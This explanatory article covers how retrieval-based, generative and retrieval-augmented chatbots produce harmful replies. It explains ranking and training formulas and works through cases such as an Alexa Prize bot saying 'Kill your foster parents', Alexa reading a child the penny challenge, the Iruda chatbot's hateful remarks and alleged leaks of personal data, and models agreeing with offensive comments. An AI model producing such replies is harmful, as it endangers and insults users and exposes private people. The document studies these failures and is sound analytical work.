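# How retrieval-based and generative dialogue systems produce harmful replies

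## How a chatbot finds or writes its reply

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with a person in text or speech. Early ones followed hand-written rules. ELIZA, from the 1960s, answered roughly as a psychotherapist would. Fang (2019) points out in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* that this role requires almost no knowledge of the real world. Such rules cover only what their author foresaw, and most later systems draw on large collections of human text instead.

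Chatbots produce replies in three main ways. A retrieval-based system chooses an existing text from a store. A generative system uses a model to write a new reply one small piece at a time. A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first looks up documents, then gives them to a generative model, which writes the reply. Any of these systems can insult a user, give dangerous advice or reveal a stranger's address. But finding and stopping a harmful reply is a different problem when the text was already in the store than when a model has just written it.

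### One question, three designs

A user might ask a chatbot, "My basil keeps wilting. What am I doing wrong?" The conversation so far, here just that one message, is the context, written c.

A retrieval-based system compares the context with the replies in its store R. Each possible reply r is a candidate, and a component called the ranker gives it a score s(c, r), which is higher the better r fits c. The system returns the candidate with the highest score:

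reply = argmax s(c, r), over all r in R

"Argmax" means "whichever r makes the score largest". Suppose the store holds a million old forum messages, including "Mine did that until I stopped watering it every day" (score 0.83), "Basil goes well with tomatoes" (0.41) and "Have you tried switching it off and on again?" (0.06). If no other message scores above 0.83, the chatbot sends the first of these word for word. The advice is decent, but "mine" refers to a plant owned by the person who wrote the message, not by the chatbot.

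Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, built both retrieval-based and generative systems at Facebook. They note that the candidates for retrieval are typically all the replies in the training data, the same human conversations used to train the ranker to recognize a fitting reply. Processing the context together with each of a million candidates would take too long, so their ranker converts contexts and candidates into numbers separately and compares them only at the last step. *A Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Neural Conversation Model* (2019) describes another way to save time, in which a quick search makes a shortlist and a slower neural ranker orders it. With either method, the set of possible replies is fixed once the store of candidates is built.

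A generative system has no such list. Its model takes in the context and computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The system picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply y, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

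p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

The upright bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given the context and all the earlier tokens. Suppose the system has answered the basil question as far as "You may be watering it too", and the model gives "often" a probability of 0.6 and "little" 0.3. A separate rule then chooses the next token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which here is "often". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three times in ten it picks "little" and the user gets the opposite advice.

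Roller and colleagues compared several such rules. Beam search keeps several partial replies and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, which excludes very unlikely ones. They found that two models that predict text equally well can give vastly different results under different rules, and that even a simple minimum length changes how people judge the replies. Anyone studying what a generative system might output therefore has to examine the model and the rule together.

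Both designs can use the same text. Roller and colleagues trained their generators on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, but an engineer could instead put such comments in a store for a chatbot to search. The store keeps the comments word for word, whereas training only uses them to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and nobody can read a comment off those.

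A RAG system begins with a search and ends with generation. It fetches the k documents that score highest for the context, often five or ten, and the model writes its reply with these in view. In the simplest form, with D standing for the top k documents, each step of the earlier formula just gains one more thing to depend on:

p(y | c, D) = p(y₁ | c, D) × p(y₂ | c, D, y₁) × p(y₃ | c, D, y₁, y₂) × …

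For the basil question, with k set to 2, the search might return one passage about pots without drainage holes and another about letting the soil dry out. The model could then write, "Check that the pot drains, and wait until the top of the soil is dry before you water again." Neither passage contains that sentence, though both support it.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the design its name. Their store was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words. Their version handles the documents one at a time and then averages:

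p(y | c) ≈ Σ p(z | c) × p(y | c, z), over the top k documents z

Here p(z | c) is the weight that the search gives to document z, and p(y | c, z) is the probability of the reply when the model sees only that document. If the drainage passage has weight 0.7 and makes a certain reply 2% likely, and the other passage has weight 0.3 and makes it 1% likely, the reply has an overall probability of 1.7%. A variant of this method averages over the documents at every token, so that one reply can draw on several of them. More recent assistants often search more than once. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes search agents that query a collection, inspect the results and query again before they answer.

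### Searching by words and by meaning

The search decides which stored text can reach the user at all. Word-overlap search scores a text by the words it shares with the query, and its standard formula, BM25, adds up one contribution for each shared word:

score = Σ idf × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

In this formula, tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, and idf is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the store. The constants k₁ and b are settings, commonly around 1.5 and 0.7 (k₁ is unrelated to the k documents above). In a store of a million messages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them, say "wilting", has a weight of about 6.9, while one that occurs in 200,000, say "keeps", has a weight of about 1.4. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a text of average length, one occurrence adds 40% of the word's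 weight, two add 57% in total and ten add 87%. The term containing b means that a long text needs more occurrences to reach the same percentage.

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, can match texts that have no words in common. A trained model turns every text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search scores two texts by the inner product of their lists, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. With lists of three numbers, a query at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and a message about drooping herbs at (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) score 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94, while a message about car insurance at (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.22. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) gives the example of someone who asks for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the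 Rings*. The passage with the answer uses the word "villain", which embedding search can match and word-overlap search would probably miss.

Neither embedding search nor BM25 is better on every task. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding search with BM25, the share of exactly correct answers on one set of questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but BM25 did slightly better on a fact-checking task full of proper names. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 50,000 short invented profiles of people and the things they like. Each query was a simple question, such as "who likes apples?", with two correct profiles. BM25 was close to perfect, but leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their first hundred results. In a version with only 46 profiles, the researchers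 replaced the liked things with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of one embedding model fell by 38.9%.

Part of the weakness of embeddings is mathematical. Weller and colleagues proved that if a search is to be able to return every possible set of k documents out of n, each with a clear lead in score over the rest, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

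where C(n, k) is the number of such sets, d is the length of the embeddings and γ is half the required lead. For sets of 100 out of a million documents and a lead of 0.2, the embeddings need at least 425 numbers, and for sets of 1,000 they need 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096, and search engines for the whole web mostly use fewer than 1,000. This is a lower bound, and real models ran into trouble well before it. It does not tell anyone which sets a given model will miss.

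The usual remedy for these blind spots is to run both word search and embedding search and merge the two ranked lists, which *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) calls hybrid search. In a test on computer code, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that a fixed merging rule beat embedding search alone on 539 held-out queries. The blind spots also matter for safety, because people searching a store for harmful text have the same tools. Searching for an insult by its words will miss synonyms, and searching by embedding may miss an exact match.

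### The Alexa Prize

Some of the best early evidence on how these designs behave in public comes from the Alexa Prize, a contest Amazon announced in September 2016. It invited university teams to build socialbots, which are chatbots for open-ended conversation about topics such as sports, politics and films. According to *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), a customer who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device reached one of the bots at random, without learning which team had built it. Afterwards the customer could give one to five stars in answer to a question that Fang quotes as "how much would you like to speak to this socialbot again?"

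The goal of the Alexa Prize was a 20-minute conversation rated at least 4. In the first final, in 2017, judges gave the winner, the University of Washington's Sounding Board, an average rating of 3.17, and its conversations lasted a little over ten minutes. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 60,000 hours of conversation with eight bots in the second contest. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues) reports over 240,000 hours with ten bots in 2019–20, when the best seven-day average rating was 3.71.

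Most entries mixed several designs. Fang's survey of them includes bots that retrieved replies from social media and film dialogue, one that searched Twitter for replies live, and one whose team paid people to write both sides of a conversation for its store of replies. Several also had neural models that generated replies, but even in the third contest Gabriel and colleagues judged that such models needed more research before teams could fully adopt them in live conversation. The contest is therefore better evidence about stored and scripted text than about generated text. The star ratings also don't measure harm, since a customer may enjoy a conversation that contains a false claim. Amazon separately monitored the bots' output for profane or offensive text. If a bot produced any, Amazon switched it off for at least six hours and until the team had dealt with the cause. Ram and colleagues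 report that this happened infrequently.

### Five kinds of harmful reply

Amazon's researchers sorted inappropriate replies into profanity, sexual content, racially offensive remarks, hate speech, insults, and threats or incitement to violence. All of these are offensive in themselves. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) took a wider view and distinguished systems that produce harmful content themselves, systems that respond badly to a user's harmful content, and systems that give unsafe advice where safety is at stake. Private information and requests for help with wrongdoing need places of their own, which makes five kinds:

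- Offensive text: insults, slurs, threats and the rest of Amazon's list, which would be objectionable after almost any message.
- Text that is harmful only in context: "Yes, I completely agree" is a pleasant reply to a remark about the weather and a vile one to a racist claim.
- False or dangerous advice: a polite recommendation to treat wilting basil with bleach and then eat it. This includes hallucination, a statement by a model that neither its sources nor the facts support, but a stored message can be just as wrong.
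- Exposed private information: a reply that contains the phone number of someone who once posted it in a forum.
- Help with a harmful request: a well-written phishing email for a user who asked for one. Lewis and colleagues already named spam and phishing among the possible misuses of RAG in 2020. A good system answers such a request with a refusal, a reply that declines it.

A single reply can belong to more than one kind, but we keep the kinds apart because a check needs different information for each. A checker can often recognise offensive text from the reply alone, but needs the conversation to catch the agreeable "yes" and some knowledge of chemistry to catch the bleach. A phone number looks the same whether it belongs to a shop or to a private person. The phishing email may match the example in a security course word for word, and a checker can tell what it is for only from the request.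 A retrieval-based system's replies exist before any conversation starts, so they can be checked in advance, which helps with the first kind but much less with the second and the fifth.

### Audit, attribution and blocking

Suppose a chatbot has recommended the bleach. Its operators now have three tasks, which people often run together under words like "transparency" or "control".

An audit examines what a system could say, before or during use. Here it would mean finding the bleach advice before a user does. Attribution identifies the source text of a reply or of a claim in it, such as a forum message from 2014. Blocking prevents the system from repeating a known harmful text or claim. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. An operator can trace the advice to its source within a minute without knowing what else is in the store. Deleting the message blocks that exact text, but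 another message may give the same advice in different words. A filter can stop every reply containing "bleach" without any attribution, but it will also stop good advice about laundry.

The common belief is that retrieved text makes all three tasks easier. Lewis and colleagues argued this early on, when they presented RAG. They wrote that the store is "human-readable" and "human-writable" because it consists of ordinary text, so people can inspect the knowledge that the model draws on and change it by editing the documents. To support the second point, they tested the system on 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With Wikipedia from 2016 as its store, the system named 70% of the 2016 holders correctly. With the 2018 version, it named 68% of the 2018 holders correctly without retraining.

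For a purely retrieval-based system, the belief is close to true by definition, since every possible reply already exists as text, even if a million messages are too many for anyone to read. For RAG, the same experiments give some reason to doubt it. After the switch to the 2018 store, the system still gave the 2016 holder's name in 12% of cases. The old name may have come from the new documents, which can mention former leaders, or from the model's parameters; the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which. On general questions for which none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer, the system still got 11.8% right. Lewis and colleagues also found that when the system wrote about Ernest Hemingway, the documents mattered for the first word of a book title but much less for the rest, which the model could complete from its training. In the last two cases the model's knowledge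 was correct and useful, but the model could also produce a harmful claim from its parameters, and deleting a document would not be enough to remove it.

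## Replies picked from stored human messages

A retrieval-based system can only repeat what people have already written, so each of its harmful replies began as somebody's message. Some of those messages were harmful when written. Others became harmful only when the system reused them in a different conversation, which the usual way of building these systems makes easy.

### From chat log to reply

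*Building a Production Model for Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (Swanson, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes how to build such a system for a company's help desk. The researchers started with 15 million messages from about 595,000 chats between customers and human agents. The agents had written a little over half of the messages, and the stored replies had to come from those.

The researchers tried two ways of choosing which messages to keep. The first was to keep the 1,000 or 10,000 messages that agents sent most often, because common messages suit many conversations and seldom contain mistakes. This left many near-duplicates. The second was to sort the agents' messages into 1,000 or 10,000 groups by similarity and keep the most common message from each group. They stopped at 10,000 because people probably could not review a longer list by hand.

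Two neural networks, called encoders, then turn text into embeddings. The context encoder processes up to the last 500 tokens of the conversation, with markers showing whether the customer or the agent wrote each message. The reply encoder processes a single stored reply. The score s(c, r) is the inner product of the two embeddings.

The reply encoder takes only the reply as input, so the system can encode every stored reply in advance. When a customer writes a message, the system encodes only the context, scores up to 10,000 replies within a few hundredths of a second, and returns the highest-scoring one word for word. If the store is much larger, the system may need to narrow it to a shortlist first.

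The drawback of this fast method is that a stored reply's embedding depends only on its words, so the conversation in which someone first wrote it doesn't affect the score. If the system stores only the replies, it has no record of that conversation.

### What the ranker learns

The chat log also supplies the training examples. Each one pairs a context c with r⁺, the reply that the human agent actually sent. The program adds k replies drawn at random from the log (Swanson and colleagues used 200) and treats them as wrong answers. Training then adjusts both encoders to reduce this quantity, the loss:

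L = −s(c, r⁺) + log Σ exp(s(c, r)), over r⁺ and the k random replies r

The formula is easier to read after a little rearranging:

L = −log [ exp(s(c, r⁺)) / Σ exp(s(c, r)) ]

The exponential function makes every score positive, and the fraction in the brackets is the true reply's share of the total. Suppose the true reply scores 3 and two random ones score 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, so the true reply's share is 84% and the loss is 0.17. If the true reply scored 1 and the random ones 3 and 0, its share would be 11% and the loss 2.17. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the reply that a person sent and lowering the scores of the others.

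This loss is standard. Roller and colleagues used it for their retrieval-based chatbot, as did *AARGH! End-to-end Retrieval-Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog* (2022). Both save time by processing examples in batches and using the true replies to the other contexts in the batch as the wrong answers. With a batch of 512, each context has one true reply and 511 wrong ones.

The formula uses only the scores and which reply a person really sent, so it has no term for harm. If the true reply is a slur and it scores 3 against 1 and 0, the loss is 0.17, the same as for a kind word with the same scores. When somebody did send a slur, training treats it as the right answer and raises its score in similar contexts. Whether this matters in practice depends on the log. Help-desk agents are mostly polite, so a ranker that imitates their choices will favour polite replies. If the log comes from a forum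 where people answer each other with insults, the ranker will learn to favour insults. Engineers can add protection separately, for instance by cleaning the store with word lists and classifiers.

Random wrong replies are also easy to reject. A ranker can tell the right reply about a phone bill from a random line about passwords almost by topic alone. When Swanson and colleagues gave their ranker ten candidates, it put the true reply first 89% of the time. That figure fell to 69% with 100 candidates, 45% with 1,000 and 23% with 10,000. Part of this drop is harmless, since a long list contains many replies that would do equally well. But when most of the wrong replies in training are obvious mismatches, the ranker gets little training in rejecting a reply that suits the topic but is wrong for this particular person.

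### An innocent line in the wrong conversation

Suppose a chatbot uses a store of old forum messages, and a user who can't sleep writes, "I took a tablet an hour ago and nothing has happened. What now?" Four of the invented candidates and their scores are:

| Stored message | Where somebody first wrote it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Just add two more, you can't really overdo it." | A thread about plant-food tablets for a large tomato | 4.1 |
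| "Give it time, mine took about three hours." | A thread about updating a tablet computer | 3.8 |
| "Don't take any more until you've asked a pharmacist." | A thread about painkillers | 3.5 |
| "Congratulations, you must be so proud!" | A thread about a graduation | 0.2 |

The chatbot sends the first message because it ranks highest, even though its lead over the pharmacist's line is small. The message was sensible advice for a tomato, but here it tells someone with sleeping pills to take two more. By the ranker's training standard, this is a good reply because it answers a question about a tablet that doesn't seem to be working. The ranker uses only the words in the left column, not the middle column, which would have shown the mistake.

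A person who checked this store in advance would probably have approved the line, because it has no swear word, name or mention of medicine. To reject it, the reviewer would have to imagine a conversation in which it does harm, and do the same for every other line, though each could be used in an unlimited number of conversations. One remedy is to keep the original thread with each reply and compare it with the new conversation. Here, that would have distinguished the thread about the tomato from the conversation about sleeping pills. Keeping the threads makes the store much larger and means it contains more of other people's conversations.

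### Reddit, Wikipedia and the penny challenge

In 2017 an Alexa Prize socialbot told an Amazon customer, "Kill your foster parents." The customer complained in a review on Amazon's website, calling it "a whole new level of creepy". An investigation found that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context, according to unnamed sources in the Reuters report *'Kill your foster parents'* (Dastin, 2018). Amazon declined to discuss particular incidents. Reuters did not print the original post, so readers cannot tell whether it was a joke, a line about a film or sincere malice.

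The report's second case has a better source, the leader of the team that built the bot. The team, from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland, had set up its bot to avoid risky subjects, but the bot recited the Wikipedia entry for masturbation to a customer. The entry could cause trouble without containing anything false or abusive. Wikipedia's editors wrote it for people who look the subject up, and the bot read it through a loudspeaker to someone who was chatting with it.

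Another bot described sex in words such as "deeper", which no list of bad words would contain. An unnamed person familiar with the incident told Dastin that catching such descriptions with a machine-learning model was "almost impossible", an opinion about the models of 2018. Dastin does not say whether the bot retrieved the description or generated it, or how often bots said such things. The three finalists of 2018 held 1.7 million conversations between August and November, and Amazon called the incidents "quite rare" without giving a number. Rohit Prasad, then head scientist for Alexa, conceded that the company was "mostly reacting at this stage".

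Amazon's own assistant failed in a similar way three years later. On 26 December 2021, Kristin Livdahl posted on Twitter that her ten-year-old had asked an Echo speaker for a challenge. Alexa replied that it had found something on the web, named the site ourcommunitynow.com and read out instructions to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and then touch a penny to the exposed prongs. This can cause electric shocks and fires. Livdahl was in the room and nobody tried it, according to the Tom's Guide article *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*.

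9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge* identifies the source as a warning article whose headline began "Watch Out, Parents". In the sentence after the passage that Alexa read out, the author told readers not to attempt the stunt. The whole article would have been reasonable to read to a family, but without that sentence the passage became a dare. The publisher repeated the warning and confirmed that Alexa had used its article, which dated from January 2020, The Jerusalem Post reported.

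The source was easy to trace because Alexa named the website in its reply, and reporters found the page within days. But a child doesn't learn what the rest of an article says from hearing the site's name, and the name may make the advice sound more reliable. *The Jerusalem Post* recalls a similar complaint from November 2020, when the British MP Andrew Percy objected that Alexa answered questions about Jews and the Holocaust with antisemitic web pages and misleading excerpts from other sources. In one of Percy's examples, Alexa attributed a claim about Jewish plans for world domination to palwatch.org. That site belongs to Palestinian Media Watch, an Israeli group that collects such statements to condemn them, so Alexa had probably presented a quotation as the site's own opinion.

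Amazon first responded publicly to Livdahl by asking for more details through a link. On 30 December a spokesperson said the company had "quickly fixed" the error once it became aware of it, according to The Hill's *Amazon updates AI after Alexa tells 10-year-old to try ‘penny challenge’*. The statement did not explain the fix. When 9to5Mac's reporter later asked Alexa similar questions, it suggested a game called "Fortnite Challenge Roulette" or defined the word "challenge". Amazon may have stopped Alexa from using web pages for such requests, or it may have blocked only this one page, leaving every other article about the stunt available. Tom's Guide asked Amazon exactly what steps it had taken.

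### Iruda

The Korean chatbot Iruda, also known as Lee Luda, picked its replies from a store of private messages. The startup Scatter Lab launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that it had more than 320,000 users by early January, 85% of them teenagers. The total later passed 750,000.

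Scatter Lab took its material from two older apps of its own, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love handed over their chats from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, and paid for an analysis of how much affection the messages showed. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, investigated what the company had then done with them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, it found two separate uses:

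- Training: about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users went into developing the model.
- The store: 100 million messages from women in their twenties went into a reply database.

When someone wrote to Iruda, it selected one of the stored messages and sent it. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021), a lawyer's commentary on the decision, describes the same division and specifies that Iruda chose a single sentence each time.

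The public first objected to the offensive replies. Bu reports in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations* that Iruda answered a question about lesbians with "disgusting" and "creepy", and said of disabled people that they had "no choice but to die". If the regulator described the system correctly, each of these sentences was first typed by a young woman to somebody she knew. She may have meant it as it sounds, or she may have been writing about a cockroach or an embarrassing day at work, since Korean sentences often leave out their subject. Only the original chat could show which she meant, but Scatter Lab said that its database consisted of individual, independent sentences.

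The messages contributed to such replies in two ways. They supplied the words, and training on them determined which of the 100 million stored sentences the system picked after a question about lesbians. Removing "disgusting" from the store would have prevented the system from using the word at all, while a better ranker could have allowed it in replies about cockroaches but not in replies about lesbians.

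Scatter Lab piloted Iruda with about 2,000 people for six months, then banned it from using the biased and violent keywords that had turned up, according to *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, an interview with the company (Chea, 2021). After that, 820,000 people talked to it and found many ways around the list. In January 2021 the chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, wrote that keywords could not block every inappropriate conversation. In the interview, Kim said that "I don't like that person" is not discriminatory in itself but can become so in the wrong context.

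The second complaint was about privacy. Users of Science of Love said that Iruda had disclosed real names, detailed addresses and bank account numbers. Some said that when they typed an ex-partner's pet name for them, Iruda answered in that person's style. Scatter Lab replied that it had deleted names, addresses and all numbers from the data, and later maintained that 19 of the roughly 20 controversial screenshots were doctored or pieced together. The regulator found, contrary to the company's first reply, that it had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. Park adds that the regulator also faulted the company for sharing chats from the reply database without disguising the people in them, though neither finding proves that any given screenshot was genuine.

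If Iruda did recite someone's address, the address came from the stored messages, because a ranker only selects existing messages. The imitation of an ex-partner is harder to explain. Iruda may have retrieved messages written by that person, or different couples may write similar messages.

Training material also leaked outside the chatbot, so filtering Iruda's replies could not have prevented it. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab kept its AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on the code-sharing site GitHub. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, and revealed people's gender and relationships.

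Scatter Lab suspended Iruda on 12 January 2021, less than three weeks after the launch. Three days later it promised to destroy both the reply database and the trained model, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. It also insisted that neither was dangerous, arguing that the database held only disconnected sentences and the model held only numbers. The argument about the model is reasonable for Iruda's replies, since the ranker could only choose from stored sentences. The argument about the database is weak, because a single sentence can contain a name and an address, and cutting a chat into sentences removes the context that would show what each one meant.

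On 28 April 2021 the regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the data protection law. Of this sum, 55.5 million won was a penalty and the other 47.8 million was an administrative fine. The regulator had never before punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. The main issue was consent. By logging in to the older apps, users had supposedly agreed to the use of their chats for "new service development", but the regulator decided that nobody could have foreseen Iruda from those words. According to Park, it also doubted that users had agreed to a service that might reveal their conversations to other people, an objection that applies most strongly to the reply store.

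Users also sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent, had not disguised the data sufficiently and could not excuse the training as "scientific research". The awards ranged from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won per person, according to Lee (2025), *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025, and Hogan Lovells still listed the case as under appeal in April 2026.

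### What a fixed list of replies does well

Despite these failures, the design has advantages. Its sentences are fluent because people wrote them. Roller and colleagues add that these sentences tend to be livelier than a generative model's most probable ones. In the help-desk study, human judges rated 80% of the replies chosen from the 10,000 most frequent messages as good or great, compared with 84% of the replies that the real agents had sent in the same chats.

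The list of possible replies is also finite, so reviewers can read all of it if it is short. At ten seconds a message, one person could read 10,000 messages in about 28 hours. Iruda's 100 million would take 278,000 hours, or nearly 140 years of full-time work. A short list has gaps, since the message the agent actually sent was among the 10,000 most frequent in only 45% of cases, and among the top 1,000 in 33%. But the judges again accepted 80% of the replies from the shorter list. A help desk can therefore manage with a list that its staff have read in full, but a socialbot that has to talk about anything from football to grief probably can't. Choosing messages by frequency also helps protect privacy, because a line that many agents have sent is unlikely to contain one customer's address.

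Finally, the system doesn't invent claims, such as a dosage or a court case that nobody has ever written down, but its statements can still be false. In a sample chat printed by Swanson and colleagues, an agent who has just looked at a customer's account assures the customer that "the payment has been posted and you're all good until next month". If that line were stored, the chatbot could send it verbatim to a customer whose payment had failed, where it would be false.

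Scatter Lab decided to stop using stored replies, and by August 2021 it was training a new version of Iruda to say only "completely new sentences" that were not in its database. For example, the chatbot might learn from "I'm still doing this" and say "I'm working hard". The company hoped that people would no longer find their own messages in a stranger's chat. The change also meant that the company would no longer have a complete list of what its chatbot could say.

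## Replies written by a trained model

Scatter Lab wanted the new Iruda to write its own sentences, but the chatbot would still learn to write them from human conversation. A generative model learns what people usually say in a given situation, including situations where they usually say something unpleasant.

### Learning the usual reaction

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token that a person really wrote more probable. For a human reply y to a context c, the loss is

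L = −log p(y₁ | c) − log p(y₂ | c, y₁) − log p(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) − …

Suppose a forum has many comments like "Cyclists who hold up traffic deserve to get hit", and 40% of the replies to them begin with "Agreed". If the model gives "Agreed" a probability of 10% after such a comment, its average loss on the first token is 0.98 (counting all other words as a single alternative). At 80% the loss is 1.05, and at 40% it is 0.67, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the model towards the rate at which people agreed, because the loss, like the ranker's, has no term for harm.

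The rule for choosing tokens can then exaggerate the pattern. Sampling starts about 40% of replies with "Agreed", as on the forum, but greedy search starts every reply with it, as long as no other first word is more common.

Engineers call a model at this stage a base model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, base models reproduce the patterns in their training data indiscriminately, so they often produce misinformation and toxic text.

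The model might continue, "Agreed, cyclists are a plague." Possibly nobody has ever typed that sentence. The model gives "Agreed" a high probability because of replies to thousands of hostile comments, and "plague" perhaps because of complaints about pigeons, tourists and leaf blowers. Each of these examples adjusted the same parameters by a tiny amount, so deleting any one of them before training would hardly have changed the result. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model may store broad patterns and little that is specific to any one training text. Investigators could trace "Kill your foster parents" to a Reddit post, but there may be no such post behind the reply about cyclists.

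### Early experiments with Twitter and Reddit

In 2017, Heriot-Watt University's Alexa Prize team trained a generative model on Twitter conversations and got replies that were interesting and mostly grammatical, "yet often offensive and politically related" (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry et al., 2017, *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue*). The team then trained a new model on about 21,000 question-and-answer pairs from Reddit, limited to small talk and free of profanity. It ran out of time to add this model to its socialbot, which chose among replies from several other components, so customers never talked to the new model.

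When the team tried film subtitles, it kept only films rated suitable for all ages and discarded replies that contained names. This left so little text that training a generative model on it became less feasible.

Two members of the team, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), then tested in *#MeToo* whether clean data would solve the problem. In about 4% of the 360,000 conversations the team had collected in the contest, the user made sexually explicit remarks. The two researchers condensed a sample of these remarks into 35 prompts, ranging from "Are you gay?" to insults and demands for sex. They sent the prompts to commercial assistants such as Siri and Alexa, rule-based chatbots such as ELIZA, "data-driven" systems and, for comparison, six chatbots designed for sexual conversation. They sorted the 689 replies into categories such as polite refusal, flirtation and retaliation.

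The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, and the rule-based chatbots often deflected. The data-driven systems were often incoherent, but some of their replies insulted the user back or could pass for flirting. The researchers' own generative model, trained on 20,000 cleaned pairs from Reddit, also gave replies that could pass for flirting. When asked about the size of its breasts, it answered, "How about you ask me?"

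Cercas Curry and Rieser concluded that the problem came from how people interpret replies, not from biased data. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that removing swear words is not enough. Twenty thousand polite exchanges can still contain plenty of banter, and "How about you ask me?" would be a good answer to a question about football. The flirtation label also depends on the reader, and both annotators were Western women of similar age.

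The study also cannot show whether retrieval or generation handles harassment better, because its data-driven group includes both NeuralConvo, which generates replies, and another system that retrieves them. The published results are mostly for the group as a whole.

### Agreeing with insults

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads, deliberately including many offensive ones, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 and Microsoft's DialoGPT add a reply to each. DialoGPT was trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Five paid annotators per thread then marked which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it. The researchers called the collection ToxiChat.

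The human replies agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones. Both models had learned the same tendency and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. When a Reddit user agreed with an offensive comment, the annotators marked the reply as offensive too in 91% of cases.

The 42% may overstate how many Reddit users shared these views. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment usually don't reply to it. If so, their objections are missing from the training data, and the model learned to treat agreement as a normal reaction.

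DialoGPT's developers tried to prevent offensive replies by removing threads with offensive phrases before training. DialoGPT produced fewer offensive replies in the 2,000 threads, 179 to GPT-3's 389. The filter removed most of the swearing, but the model could still be offensive without it. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained any of 378 listed bad words and expressions, compared with 40% of GPT-3's.

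Facebook's Blender, the generative chatbot built by Roller and colleagues, was further trained on about 5,000 polite conversations. Human judges compared it with DialoGPT on 250 offensive threads. Blender was offensive about half as often, in 13.6% of replies against 26.0%, but it agreed with the offensive comment more often, in 26.0% against 21.2%. It tended to open with phrases such as "I know right?" Blender also disagreed more often, in 14.4% of replies against 7.2%, so part of the difference in agreement is that it took a side more often.

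### One hundred replies from a public chatbot

All of these tests used prompts or threads that researchers had picked for being difficult. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) instead studied ordinary conversations between Amazon customers and Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University's socialbot in the third Alexa Prize. One part of the bot used a small generative model, GPT-2-medium, to chat about everyday matters such as food, family and weekend plans. For each turn, the model wrote 20 candidate replies, and the bot normally used the longest one that contained a question.

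An annotator checked a random sample of 100 of these replies for seven types of error. In 31 cases, the model had little chance of replying well because the user had said something unintelligible or was already annoyed. The right-hand column excludes those cases.

| Error | All 100 replies | The 69 fair chances |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the user said | 20% | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 17% | 10.1% |
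| Makes a strange or false assumption | 15% | 17.4% |
| Is unclear | 12% | 7.2% |
| Asks for something the user has already said | 12% | 15.9% |
| Repeats itself | 6% | 4.3% |
| Insults the user or somebody else | 1% | 1.4% |
| At least one of these | 53% | 46.4% |

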